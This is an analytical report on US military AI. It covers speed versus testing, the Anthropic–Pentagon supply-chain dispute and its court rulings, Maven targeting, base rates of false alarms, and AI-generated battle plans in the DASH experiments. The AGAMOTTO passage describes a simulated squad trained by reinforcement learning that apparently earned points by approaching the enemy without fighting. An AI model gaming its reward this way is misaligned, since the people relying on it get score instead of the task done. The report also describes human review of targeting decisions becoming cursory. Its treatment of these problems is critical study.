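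The harm c from a failure depends heavily on the task. If a chatbot garbles a travel form, somebody can fill it in again, so the department is probably right not to spend a year testing for that, but a targeting error can kill people. Poor testing can also leave a force without the advantage it was rushing to gain. The US Navy entered the Second World War with a torpedo, the Mark 14, that it had barely tested with live warheads. The torpedo ran too deep and often failed to explode, and the navy did not fix these faults until late 1943. The navy had limited its testing more to save money than to save time, but a rushed weapon can fail in the same way.

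Some of the most telling evidence on c for current models comes from the government's own lawyers. At a hearing in July 2026, they argued that the Defense Department has to be able to trust its supplier because AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department cannot properly evaluate them (Fortune, 2026). But if the department cannot evaluate the models, it does not know c, and so has little basis for ranking the risks of delay above those of imperfect alignment.

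### The case for haste, and the case against

Supporters of faster adoption can answer the one-in-fifty argument with deterrence. A force that visibly has working AI may never need to use it, because a rival who expects to lose will not attack. Deterrence also means that a state loses more by falling behind than it gains by getting ahead. Suppose being ahead is worth only 1, being behind is worth −5 because it invites an attack, and accidents still subtract 2. If B tests, A should test too, since rushing would bring 1 − 2 = −1. If B rushes, A should rush, since −2 is better than −5. It is now stable for both states to test or for both to rush, and which happens depends on what each expects the other to do.

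In the deterrence version, credible evidence that B tests its systems is enough to let A do the same, whereas in the original game A would still gain by rushing. So a government that gives deterrence as its reason for speed has a strong interest in inspections, shared testing standards or anything else that lets each side see that the other is being cautious. It also has a reason not to announce that speed wins, because a rival would then expect it to rush.

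Hegseth also argues that using AI in the field reveals things that laboratory testing cannot. The memorandum calls for putting AI "in operators' hands", gathering feedback within days and sending out updates faster than an enemy can adapt. If early fielding uncovers faults sooner, it lowers c as well as raising v. This argument is persuasive for tools whose mistakes do little harm and are easy to notice. It works badly for targeting, where nobody may ever report that a truck destroyed in a strike was carrying civilian goods.

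Critics of the race argument accept that armed forces need AI, but they object to using a rival's pace as a reason to cut testing in general, because v and c have to be judged for each task. On the numbers above, the critics have the stronger argument about weapons in peacetime, and Hegseth has the stronger argument about office software and some tools in a war already under way, a distinction the memorandum does not make.

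### Anthropic and the Pentagon

One supplier, Anthropic, tried to limit how the military used its AI. US defence and intelligence agencies had used its language model, Claude, since 2024, including through other companies' software. Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. These limits were purely contractual. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the defence department used the model.

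In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" as a condition of joining GenAI.mil. The company gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. Anthropic objected to the surveillance uses because AI makes possible things that "existing law was not written to address", so a promise to stay within the law would not be much of a limit.

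According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, the department responded that it, "not a private company", must judge which functions are safe for its AI tools. Hegseth told Amodei on 24 February 2026 that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, has since defended this view in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), arguing that a supplier who reserves control over lawful military uses creates "operational uncertainty".

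An officer planning an operation needs to know that the software will work on the day. Michael wrote that an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's part in a sensitive operation abroad raised doubts about whether the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding.

Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. His own memorandum had given the department until July to change its contracts, so this deadline was also induced. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and in early March Hegseth formally declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products might expose military systems to sabotage. The department then allowed up to 180 days to remove Claude.

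Because Hegseth relied on two statutes, Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and the courts have disagreed. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic kept backdoor access to deployed models, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin added that the department is free to choose another supplier.

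The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The 2018 law in that case covers the risk that somebody may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and the majority held that good intentions make no difference. Anthropic said it had no kill switch, but the judges answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the department cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber".

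On this reasoning, the faster the department fields new models, the more exposed it is to its supplier. A force that wants every new model within thirty days has to trust the company that trains it each time, whereas keeping one tested model for three years would leave it with little to fear from the next version. Changing supplier does not remove the problem, because other companies' models change just as often.

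Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as requiring deception or subversion, and so as not covering "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She also warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will face the same choice between accepting the secretary's terms and being officially labelled a security threat.

Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Former CIA director Leon Panetta is among those supporting the request (Law360, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably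 agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the court acts, both rulings stand, and the department may keep Claude out of its systems under the 2018 law.

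## How does AI turn sensor data into a picture a commander can act on?

US forces have used Claude through systems such as the Maven Smart System, a targeting and planning platform that the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. Language models are a recent addition to it. The platform came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, when its drones and satellites were already recording far more than its analysts could watch.

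### More footage than analysts

The US military collects more imagery than its analysts can review. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a think tank explainer, cites a 2022 estimate by the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. At that rate, keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts, and the Pentagon collects far more than Maxar does. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, some drones filmed around the clock and nobody looked at the footage. In *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which handles imagery for the US military, expects the volume to keep growing and perhaps triple within five to ten years.

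The "swivel chair" routine also took up analysts' time before they looked at anything, and some carried printouts from one terminal to another. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Project Maven until 2021, has said that people spent 97 per cent of their time getting the data together and 3 per cent analysing it. His figures are an estimate from memory, but if they are roughly right, software that only gathers the data could save far more time than software that recognises tanks, because doing the analysis twice as fast would save less than 2 per cent of the working day.

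### From a feed to a strike order

Maven starts by taking in data feeds, which can include drone video, satellite radar, intercepted signals and written reports. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, had connected 179 data sources to its version by 2024. In the case of the launcher by the wood, the drone's video would be one of many feeds.

Computer-vision models trained on pictures that people have labelled then search the images and draw a yellow box around anything that resembles a labelled object. An analyst looks at the box and accepts or rejects the label. Accepted objects go on a shared map that also shows friendly units and what the military knows about civilians in the area.

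When a user selects the truck on the map, the software proposes aircraft, rocket batteries or other weapons that could strike it, and ranks them by factors such as time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result through the same feeds. Staff used to do this across "six, eight, ten" separate systems, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026).

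Language models run on top of these systems and let an analyst type a question about the battlefield instead of searching the map. CSIS reports that Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at NGA, described two further uses: helping analysts work out what an enemy intends, and searching thousands of detections for patterns over time. A model might find, for example, that a fuel tanker has visited the same wood on each of the last four Tuesdays. The department used Claude for this work until the dispute with Anthropic. Emil Michael conceded that the department had depended on one supplier and could not easily switch on another supplier's models inside classified networks.

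People do less in the targeting cycle than they used to. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a history of Project Maven, told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that Maven's developers counted six points in the cycle where a person acted. With the software, computers took over at three of them and a person only supervised at one. A commander still made the final decision to strike. Manson was describing the system as of 2023 and 2024, before language models had much of a role.

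The analyst's check can also become very cursory. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, Kraus (2026) reports that one officer described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Some intelligence is now issued without any such check. ExecutiveGov's *NGA Adopts Standardized Disclosure for AI-Generated Intel* reports that by mid-2025 NGA was routinely issuing machine-made products with a label informing readers that each "has not been touched by human hands".

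### How good are the detections?

Project Maven sent the first version of its algorithms to US special operators in Somalia at the end of 2017, and the operators soon disconnected them. The software analyzed each frame of video separately, so its markers flickered on and off, and it marked everything. The project then sent someone who knew the analysts' work, and the operators began using the software again with this person's help. During one live raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom no human screener had noticed. Even so, more than half of its detections were still wrong.

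Google, an early Maven contractor, let its contract lapse in 2019 after its staff protested. Palantir built the platform that soldiers use now. The war in Ukraine was Maven's first large test. From 2022, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to find Russian equipment and passed the locations to Ukraine as "points of interest", up to 267 a day.

The accuracy of image recognition has depended heavily on conditions. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, falling to 30 per cent in snow, according to 2024 Bloomberg figures cited in the Kyiv Independent. Another review of Manson's book, *Point, click, destroy*, reports that models with a 70 per cent success rate in Afghanistan managed 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people appeared against jungle instead of pale dust. Image recognition has improved a great deal since,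 and NGA now refers to models that meet or exceed human performance, though it gives no test results. Unfamiliar surroundings remain a problem because nobody can collect images of the next war in advance.

This history partly supports Hegseth's argument for fielding AI early. Cukor argued that only real use would make the software good, and the repairs did come from people who used it. But those repairs took years, and for part of that time the operators were right to leave the system unplugged.

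### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The most quoted figure about Maven comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which soldiers practise finding, choosing and striking targets, first in simulations and eventually with live rounds. The 18th Airborne Corps began the series in 2020 and, according to the Department of War, now holds the exercises three times a year. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reported that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven had matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's cell for urgent targets, which had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in US history. A year later, NGA's director said that the 20 had come to "match and even exceed" the larger cell (Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*).

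Neither account defines "performance", which could mean targets per day or minutes per target, and neither gives the number of targets either cell got wrong. Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, drew on interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors and on watching one development exercise, and deliberately left out operational details. The 2003 cell was fighting a war, while the 20 were firing at practice targets.

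The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of AI either. Maven also gave army units easy access to satellite images and replaced a manual approval process with a digital one, and both changes would have saved labour without image recognition. The figure of 20 also leaves out some of the people whose work the cell relied on. Company engineers sat beside the soldiers in exercises, and NGA has planned to spend more than $700 million on having people label images. Still, these factors seem unlikely to account for the whole difference. If the fair comparison were 400 people against 2,000, the saving would still be fivefold.

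An NGA official said that US forces could once hit fewer than 100 targets a day, that computer vision raised this to 1,000, and that language models raised it to 5,000 (Manson, 2026, *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*). By the Pentagon's count, US forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days in the war with Iran, or about 340 a day (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). If these figures are right, finding targets was probably no longer what limited the pace of strikes.

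Army leaders hope to go faster. Probasco describes their goal as 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, each to choose or dismiss a target. If all 20 people in a cell did nothing else, each would have 72 seconds per decision. Unless the enemy is about to act on a similar scale, the Army is imposing that deadline on itself.

### Ukraine's Delta

Ukraine's shared picture began with volunteers. A group called Aerorozvidka started Delta in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers in the Donbas, and the defence ministry took it over in 2023. The think tank CEPA compares it to the operations rooms of the Battle of Britain, where staff combined reports from radar and human observers into one picture of the air war. Soldiers open Delta on a phone or tablet. Its data are stored on servers abroad, out of reach of Russian missiles, and troops at the front mostly connect through Starlink satellites. In July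 2024, its developers tested whether it could exchange data with allied systems at an exercise run by NATO Allied Command Transformation (*Battlefield Innovation*, 2024).

According to CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*, Ukrainian personnel were entering more than 600,000 enemy objects a month. Avengers, the ministry's image-recognition software, was detecting about 12,000 pieces of equipment a week, or about 52,000 a month. The two counts may overlap, but people were clearly still supplying most of the information.

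Each object on Delta's map comes with an image and its source, and a user can contact the soldier who reported it. An officer who doubts a report of a launcher can ask the soldier whether it left tyre tracks. A yellow box marks an object that no person reported, so the officer has no one to ask, but an analyst can go back to the footage.

### Why more information need not mean better understanding

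Information goes out of date at different rates. Suppose mobile launchers stay at a site for forty minutes on average and may leave at any moment. Ten minutes after a sighting, the chance that the launcher is still there is e^(−10/40), or 78 per cent. After an hour it is 22 per cent, and after four hours almost zero. If the map shows the same icon in all three cases, old sightings make it fuller but less accurate. Delta never deletes anything, which helps users trace how a front has changed but makes the date on each entry essential.

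A record of a building's use may be correct when an analyst writes it but wrong ten years later because the use has changed. Faulty historical data appears to have led to the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, according to *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI. Software that finds and combines records faster does not update them, and it may make the problem worse if it leaves less time to ask when a person last looked at the building.

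Combining sources can also make weak evidence look strong. If three agencies each report a launcher at the wood, the map may show three confirmations. But if all three relied on the same intercepted radio message, there is only one. A language model's summary of the reports may well repeat that they agree. Software can help with the opposite error, failing to connect scattered records. In Afghanistan, Palantir's earlier platform combined such records and revealed that US forces had raided one location at least 20 times.

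Data can be precise and still be wrong. In 2001 US troops in Afghanistan called in a strike with a device whose battery had run out. When the device restarted, it replaced the enemy's coordinates with its own, and the missile hit the Americans. The coordinates would not have looked odd to whoever received them.

That was an accident, but an enemy can do such things on purpose. In *The Triage Trap* (2026), Eli Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, cites open-source accounts of Chinese exercises in the Gobi Desert. Decoy artillery and misleading movements reportedly drew strikes away from real equipment, and one side lost about half its force. Talbert cautions that the accounts give few details. Ukraine's defence ministry says that Avengers can tell decoys from real targets, but that may be true only of decoys it has already encountered.

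Each additional data feed gives an opponent another way to insert false information. During the war in Ukraine, Maven took in social media posts, including the locations of explosions that members of the public had filmed. Anyone can post an old video with a new location. A false post matters little if analysts send a drone to check it, but it matters a great deal if the system counts it as one of three confirmations.

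### A detector that is right 95 per cent of the time

Even with accurate, current data, a good detector produces mostly false alarms when it searches for something rare. Suppose a region contains 10,000 vehicles, of which 20 are missile launchers. Software that flags 95 per cent of launchers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of other vehicles would flag 19 launchers and 499 other vehicles. Fewer than 4 per cent of its 518 flags would be correct.

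In general, let b be the share of vehicles that are launchers, s the chance that the software flags a launcher, and f the chance that it flags something else. The chance that a flagged vehicle really is a launcher is

s b / (s b + f (1 − b))

When b is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless f is tiny too. A commander therefore learns little from a figure such as "identifies a tank 84 per cent of the time". It gives s, but the number of false alarms depends on f and b.

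A second check helps if it is independent of the first, meaning that a vehicle misidentified by the first check is no more likely than any other to be misidentified by the second. If three such checks are each right 95 per cent of the time, combining them makes errors much rarer.

| Independent checks passed | Launchers | Other vehicles | Share that are launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 499 | 4% |
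| 2 | 18 | 25 | 42% |
| 3 | 17 | 1 | 93% |

The commander in the earlier example, who would strike only above 90 per cent, would be satisfied after three checks. But if the second and third checks use the same blurred image as the first, and so make the same mistakes, the share stays at 4 per cent however many times the label changes colour. An analyst who clicks "accept" adds information only if they use knowledge or evidence that the software did not have.

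Analysts can also change b by narrowing the search. If other intelligence leads them to a depot where one vehicle in ten is a launcher, about 68 per cent of the same software's flags are correct. Military users do work like this, so the 4 per cent figure applies only to a blind search. It is still a reason for caution about wide automatic searches, and NGA's models produce millions of detections a day.

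### What the commander never sees

Reviewing the 518 flags at a minute each would take one analyst more than eight hours. One remedy is to make the software stricter. Suppose it now flags only 70 per cent of launchers, but only one in a thousand other vehicles. The analyst receives 24 flags, 14 of them correct, but the software misses six launchers, and the analyst cannot tell from the screen that they exist.

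Talbert calls this kind of loss the triage trap: the software determines which options reach the commander before the commander weighs any. Talbert distinguishes it from automation bias, in which a person follows a machine's advice despite available evidence that it is wrong. An officer with automation bias sees several targets on the screen and picks the wrong one because the system recommended it. In the triage trap, the screen shows one target, and the officer can only approve or refuse it. Training people to be more sceptical would help the first officer but not the second, who has nothing to compare the target with.

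Talbert saw a small version of this in a training exercise. Software was searching a hotel's camera feeds for a role-player, who left by a side exit in a simple disguise with head lowered. The software had not malfunctioned, but it ranked that exit's camera below others where it had found better matches. An analyst rewound the footage only because another sensor suggested that the person had gone, and recognised the role-player by an uneven walk.

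The same thing can happen to courses of action. A list of weapons ranked by time to strike, distance and fuel doesn't include the option of holding fire and letting the drone follow the truck. The commander may still think of that option, but the list makes striking the default, and a commander with 72 seconds is less likely to look beyond the list. The commander therefore has less control than their full formal authority suggests.

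Talbert's main remedy is to require systems to show competing explanations, alternative targets or their own uncertainty, even when this takes longer. Talbert would relax this requirement for missile defence, where seconds matter, but keep it for deliberate strikes.

Human staffs have always filtered information for commanders too, and more slowly than AI. Generals have never seen the raw reports. Captains and majors drop most of them, for reasons they seldom write down, and before Maven much of the drone footage reached nobody. Human filtering isn't safe either. In August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul, carried out without Maven, killed ten civilians. One member of the Maven team has argued that better AI on the video feed would have saved them. Nobody can test that claim, but the alternative to flawed AI filtering is human filtering, which is also flawed.

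Engineers can also rerun software with a looser setting and examine what it discarded, which they cannot do with people. Spot checks alone would not be enough. In the example above, an analyst who checked 100 vehicles at random from the 9,976 that the stricter software ignored would have only about a 6 per cent chance of finding at least one of the six launchers. Exercise staff would learn more by hiding launchers of their own and counting how many reach the commander's screen.

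The reply is strongest where nobody would otherwise look at the data, as with the unwatched footage. It is weaker where software replaces several analysts who would have looked at the same thing, because different analysts miss different things, and a major who distrusts their list can ask what was left off. A single model misses the same things in every headquarters that runs it, and more than 100,000 people now use Maven. An enemy who discovers a disguise that the model ranks low can use it against all those headquarters until somebody notices. In Scarlet Dragon, soldiers noticed when algorithms grew less accurate and switched them off, which they could do because they could still recognize the right answer themselves.

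## How fast and how good are machine-made courses of action?

Software can now draft proposed courses of action in seconds. How much that helps depends on how many of the proposals would work and how long people need to find out. An analyst who doubts a label on a truck can look at the truck again, but a staff can't see in advance how a plan will turn out, so it has to think the plan through, test it in a simulation or take it on trust.

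### How software builds a plan

Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, divide military planning into four steps. A staff analyses the mission, develops several courses of action, tests them by wargaming and chooses one. Software can develop and test the courses of action once people have supplied the goal, the available units and constraints such as fuel or time. It also needs a forecast of the enemy's actions, and Park and colleagues warn that a bad forecast can ruin the plans built on it.

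*Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) describes a program from the Swedish Defence Research Agency that searches for ways to place up to 16 platoons in 14 areas to stop an advancing battalion. Ten platoons allow 14^10 placements, or about 289 billion, which is too many to test. The program starts with 256 placements spread evenly across the possibilities, simulates the fighting for each and scores the result. It then creates new placements by moving one platoon in a good placement or by mixing two good placements, and drops the worst placement whenever a new one joins the pool. With ten platoons, it stops after testing about 4,500 placements, which takes roughly seven and a half minutes.

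The score, which the program tries to make as low as possible, is

score = R + 0.2 B − 0.1 E

where R is the enemy strength that breaks through, B is the defenders' losses and E is the enemy's losses. Any enemy strength that breaks through is also strength the enemy has not lost, so each extra unit of it really costs 1.1. The program will therefore let another 0.2/1.1, or 0.18, units of enemy strength through in order to save one unit of its own. If a placement saves three platoons, the program accepts it even if half a platoon more of the enemy gets past. A commander with a town behind the line might refuse that trade. The two weights are an example of what Goldfarb and Lindsay call judgment, and the formula has no term for civilians at all.

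The simulation ignores terrain and weather, and the enemy keeps to its route whatever the defenders do. A more realistic test needs an enemy that reacts. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports that the US Air Force plans to use the same planning tools for both sides in its wargames. Eliahu Niewood, who directs the service's studies and analysis, acknowledged that adversaries "may think differently than we do". Using one tool for both sides could easily mean testing its plans against an opponent with the same blind spots.

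### A squad that learned to walk

Software can also learn by trial and error in a simulation, which is called reinforcement learning. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) tried this for small units, whose leaders often have only a few hours to plan and no staff to help. The AGAMOTTO prototype, from the US Army Cyber Institute at West Point, copies a leader's map into a simulator. Corbett had a simulated squad of about ten soldiers learn to destroy an enemy squad in a mock village at a California training centre. The software ran on a computer that cost $4,000 to $5,000, similar to one a unit might carry, and had to produce an answer within six hours.

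Training took 3.8 hours, with the simulator running at 50 times normal speed. The squad's scores rose and levelled off, a sign that it had learned something, but it killed no enemies. Corbett tried four variations, and none met the standard for success. The only one that produced any kills averaged one enemy killed and 0.5 friendly losses per run.

Corbett thinks the software settled early on an adequate route and stopped looking for better ones. The scoring system may have encouraged this. Destroying the enemy squad earned 5 points plus 0.45 for each soldier killed, or about 9.5 in total. Each decision that brought the squad closer to the enemy earned 0.002 points, and a run could last 5,000 steps. If every step counted as a decision, a squad that kept moving closer could earn 10 points without firing. Three of the five versions averaged between 7.75 and 8.66 points with no kills, which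 fits this explanation.

AGAMOTTO did better at rehearsing a plan that a person had already made. It could play back a squad's route and estimate how long the move would take, although its simulated soldiers cannot take cover in buildings or call for artillery. Corbett now proposes to start the learning from the leader's own plan, which should be a better starting point than random wandering even if it is far from ideal, but this has not been tested.

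### Plans from language models

A language model can draft a plan from a written description, so it needs no training for each new mission. *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025) describes one such system, COA-GPT, which takes military doctrine and a mission described in text or images and returns courses of action within seconds. But a plan that reads well may still include a move that the units cannot carry out.

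One remedy is to check the model's plans in a simulation. In *IFPV* (2026), several language-model agents turn a commander's intent into detailed actions, which the system then tests against a simulated opponent. Mission success was 19.4 per cent higher and average cost 41.7 per cent lower than with a language model that wrote the whole plan in one step. This is good evidence for dividing up the work and checking it, but weaker evidence on whether the plans would satisfy an experienced officer, because the comparison was with another machine.

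The US military is building a much larger system of this type, Thunderforge, which Drinkall (2025) describes in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*. The Pentagon awarded the project in March 2025 to a team including Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft. The system combines language models with simulations to draft operation plans and orders and to wargame courses of action, initially for the American headquarters responsible for the Pacific and Europe. Park and colleagues point out that secrecy makes it hard to judge how well any such system works.

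### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has published more on this than most militaries. Its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, is a series of two-week experiments in Las Vegas. During each experiment, software teams, mostly from private companies, write planning tools. Air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons from a control centre, then work through simulated problems with and without the tools. According to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, the Air Force divides command and control into 52 separate decisions, and each DASH covers one small part of the process.

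The Air Force's DASH-1 sprint, in April 2025, was about deciding which actions against a target or other object are possible, permissible and desirable. In an official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, Henley (2025) reports that crews using software tools decided seven times faster and that the software produced three times as many valid solutions. Machine errors were "on par with human error". The crews always worked without the tools first and then faced a similar scenario with them, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

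The task in DASH-2, held in July 2025, was to match weapons to targets. A general on the programme told reporters that staff had produced three options in about 16 minutes, while software produced ten in about eight seconds (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). That is 320 seconds per option against 0.8, a 400-fold difference. The programme's director, Colonel John Ohlund, put the gain in speed at sixteenfold, so the size of the advantage depends heavily on what is counted.

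The general added that some of the software's options were not completely viable. Yet the official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (Henley, 2025), describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". These statements can both be true if the software generates more options than people do. At 70 per cent accuracy, three human options would include about one bad one, and ten machine options would include three. One company's tool did score 70 per cent, though a single correction would have raised its score above 90. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, so at 70 per cent accuracy more than 1,800 of each company's solutions would be wrong.

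DASH-3 followed in September 2025 and required whole courses of action, including the refuelling, jamming and reconnaissance that a strike needs. The tools took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and only 48 per cent of their plans met the same standard, according to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

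### How much does the 97 per cent mean?

Ohlund gave most of the caveats himself in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers chose problems outside the participants' normal training, such as protecting a disabled Navy vessel, and deliberately put the participants under stress. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of guidance and weapons data beforehand, but people, unlike the software, forgot it under pressure. The company behind the best tool had also reworked every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance so that its software could use them. Somebody would have to do the same preparation in a war, and the one-minute figure does not include it.

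The result still has some value despite these conditions, because tired people face unfamiliar problems in war too, and a tool that stores the range of every missile would help them. But DASH-3 provides little evidence about experienced staff doing familiar work. It also compares the best of several tools with the people's overall result. It would have been fairer to compare the average tool with that result, or the best tool with the best human crew.

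A commander needs only one viable plan, so the low human score matters less if somebody can tell which plans are viable. If a staff writes three plans, each with a 48 per cent chance of being viable, and their faults are unrelated, the chance that at least one is viable is 1 − 0.52³, or 86 per cent.

Generating courses of action was also only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. If software did all 13, each correctly 97 per cent of the time, and nobody corrected anything along the way, the chance of an error-free plan would be 0.97¹³, or about 67 per cent. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point.

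In May 2026 the Air Force ran a larger experiment, MASH, which linked the functions from the first three DASH rounds. One tool recommended actions, another matched weapons to them and a third built the supporting plan. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* quotes a captain who said that a single tasking had taken the team 50 minutes to an hour, and that with the tools they could do five or six in that time. This was one team's impression after a week of practice. Ohlund described "initial trends" to DefenseScoop for *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, but the Air Force was still analysing its data and he gave no viability figures.

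Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports neither speeds nor viability rates for another DASH, held in July 2026. The organisers changed the rules of engagement partway through and set ambiguous problems for which, in Ohlund's words, "there is no perfect answer". Commanders face many such problems, but a percentage of correct plans means much less when graders could reasonably disagree about which plans are correct.

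### From 46 minutes to 30

Even a perfect planning tool speeds up only the planning. If a strike needs 16 minutes for planning, 10 for approval and 20 for the aircraft to arrive, it takes 46 minutes in total. Software that cut the planning to eight seconds would make that step 120 times faster but would reduce the total only to about 30 minutes. An even faster planner would save at most another eight seconds.

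Before the software, approval took 10 of the 26 minutes that the headquarters spent on the strike. It now accounts for almost all of the headquarters' time, so anyone who wants to save more will look at approval next. Whether approval needs to be faster depends on the target. A launcher that stays put for 40 minutes would have escaped the original strike by six minutes. With the software, the aircraft can arrive almost ten minutes before it leaves, and the commander could use that time for a second look. If the launcher leaves after 25 minutes, the enemy creates the pressure to approve faster, but if the target is a bridge that nobody is about to use, that pressure comes from the commander's own side.

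The pressure grows when plans arrive more often, because they begin to queue. Ohlund notes that an air battle manager has no authority to order a space or cyber operation and prepares options for a general instead. Suppose one officer with that authority takes ten minutes on average to review a plan, or six plans an hour. If plans arrive at random and reviews vary randomly in length, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average time from submission to decision as 1/(m − n) hours, where m is the number of plans the officer can review in an hour and n is the number that arrive in that time. The table applies this formula to a team like the captain's, whose output rises from one plan an hour to five.

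| | Planning | Waiting and review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools, one officer, ten-minute reviews | 60 min | 12 min | 72 min |
| Tools, one officer, ten-minute reviews | 12 min | 60 min | 72 min |
| Tools, one officer, five-minute reviews | 12 min | 9 min | 21 min |
| Tools, two officers, ten-minute reviews | 12 min | 12 min | 24 min |

With the tools, the team gets five times as many plans approved, but each takes as long as before because the time saved in planning is spent waiting for review. The officer has a strong temptation to cut five minutes from each review, since that would save 51 minutes per plan. A second officer would save nearly as much time without shortening any review. But adding reviewers is harder where only one senior commander may approve a certain type of strike, and some plans may need the consent of several commanders.

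### Errors that read well

Reviews take time because the mistakes are rarely obvious. In DASH-2, the faulty options had problems such as a sensor unsuited to the weather. A reviewer needs only seconds to reject a plan that sends tanks to intercept aircraft. But to notice the wrong sensor, the reviewer has to know the forecast, what weather each sensor works in and which parts of the plan depend on that sensor, which is much of the knowledge needed to write the plan.

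Suppose a proper check takes four minutes and 70 per cent of the plans are sound. Checking all ten of the software's options takes 40 minutes, more than twice as long as the staff needed to write three of their own. The reviewer does better to start at the top of the list and stop at the first sound plan. That takes 4/0.7, or just under six minutes, on average, so the software still saves time. But the gain over 16 minutes is less than threefold, a long way from 400. (Plans written by people need checking too, as the 48 per cent in DASH-3 suggests, though their authors can at least explain why they chose that sensor.)

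Reviewers also miss faulty plans. If this reviewer misses one in five, about 8 per cent of the plans they accept will be faulty. If 97 per cent of the plans were sound, that figure would fall to 0.6 per cent. This assumes that the reviewer stays just as alert when almost every plan is sound, which is optimistic because people are prone to automation bias.

A simple program can do some of the checking, such as comparing fuel with distance or sensors with the forecast, much faster than a person can. But it catches only the mistakes that somebody thought to list. The general blamed DASH-2's errors partly on developers who had two weeks to include all the right factors, and a team that leaves weather out of its planner may leave it out of its checker too. In DASH-3, the simulation could not fully represent weather, so staff had to announce closed airfields and delays by hand.

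### More options, or more of the same

Air Force officials present the number of options as an advantage, and it can be one. A sergeant at DASH-2 told DefenseScoop that when he wanted to investigate something, he automatically thought of a reconnaissance aircraft, though a satellite might do the job without endangering a crew. Battle managers know their own service's equipment best, and a list that includes ships, satellites and cyber operations can remind them of other options.

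But 6,000 solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem, more than anyone can weigh. Most are also likely to resemble one another, because a search that keeps refining its best candidates produces many small variations on them. Schubert and colleagues warn against showing a commander only the top plan, because the commander then falls into Talbert's triage trap and may end up ignoring the system. They also warn that showing many near-copies gives the commander hardly more choice.

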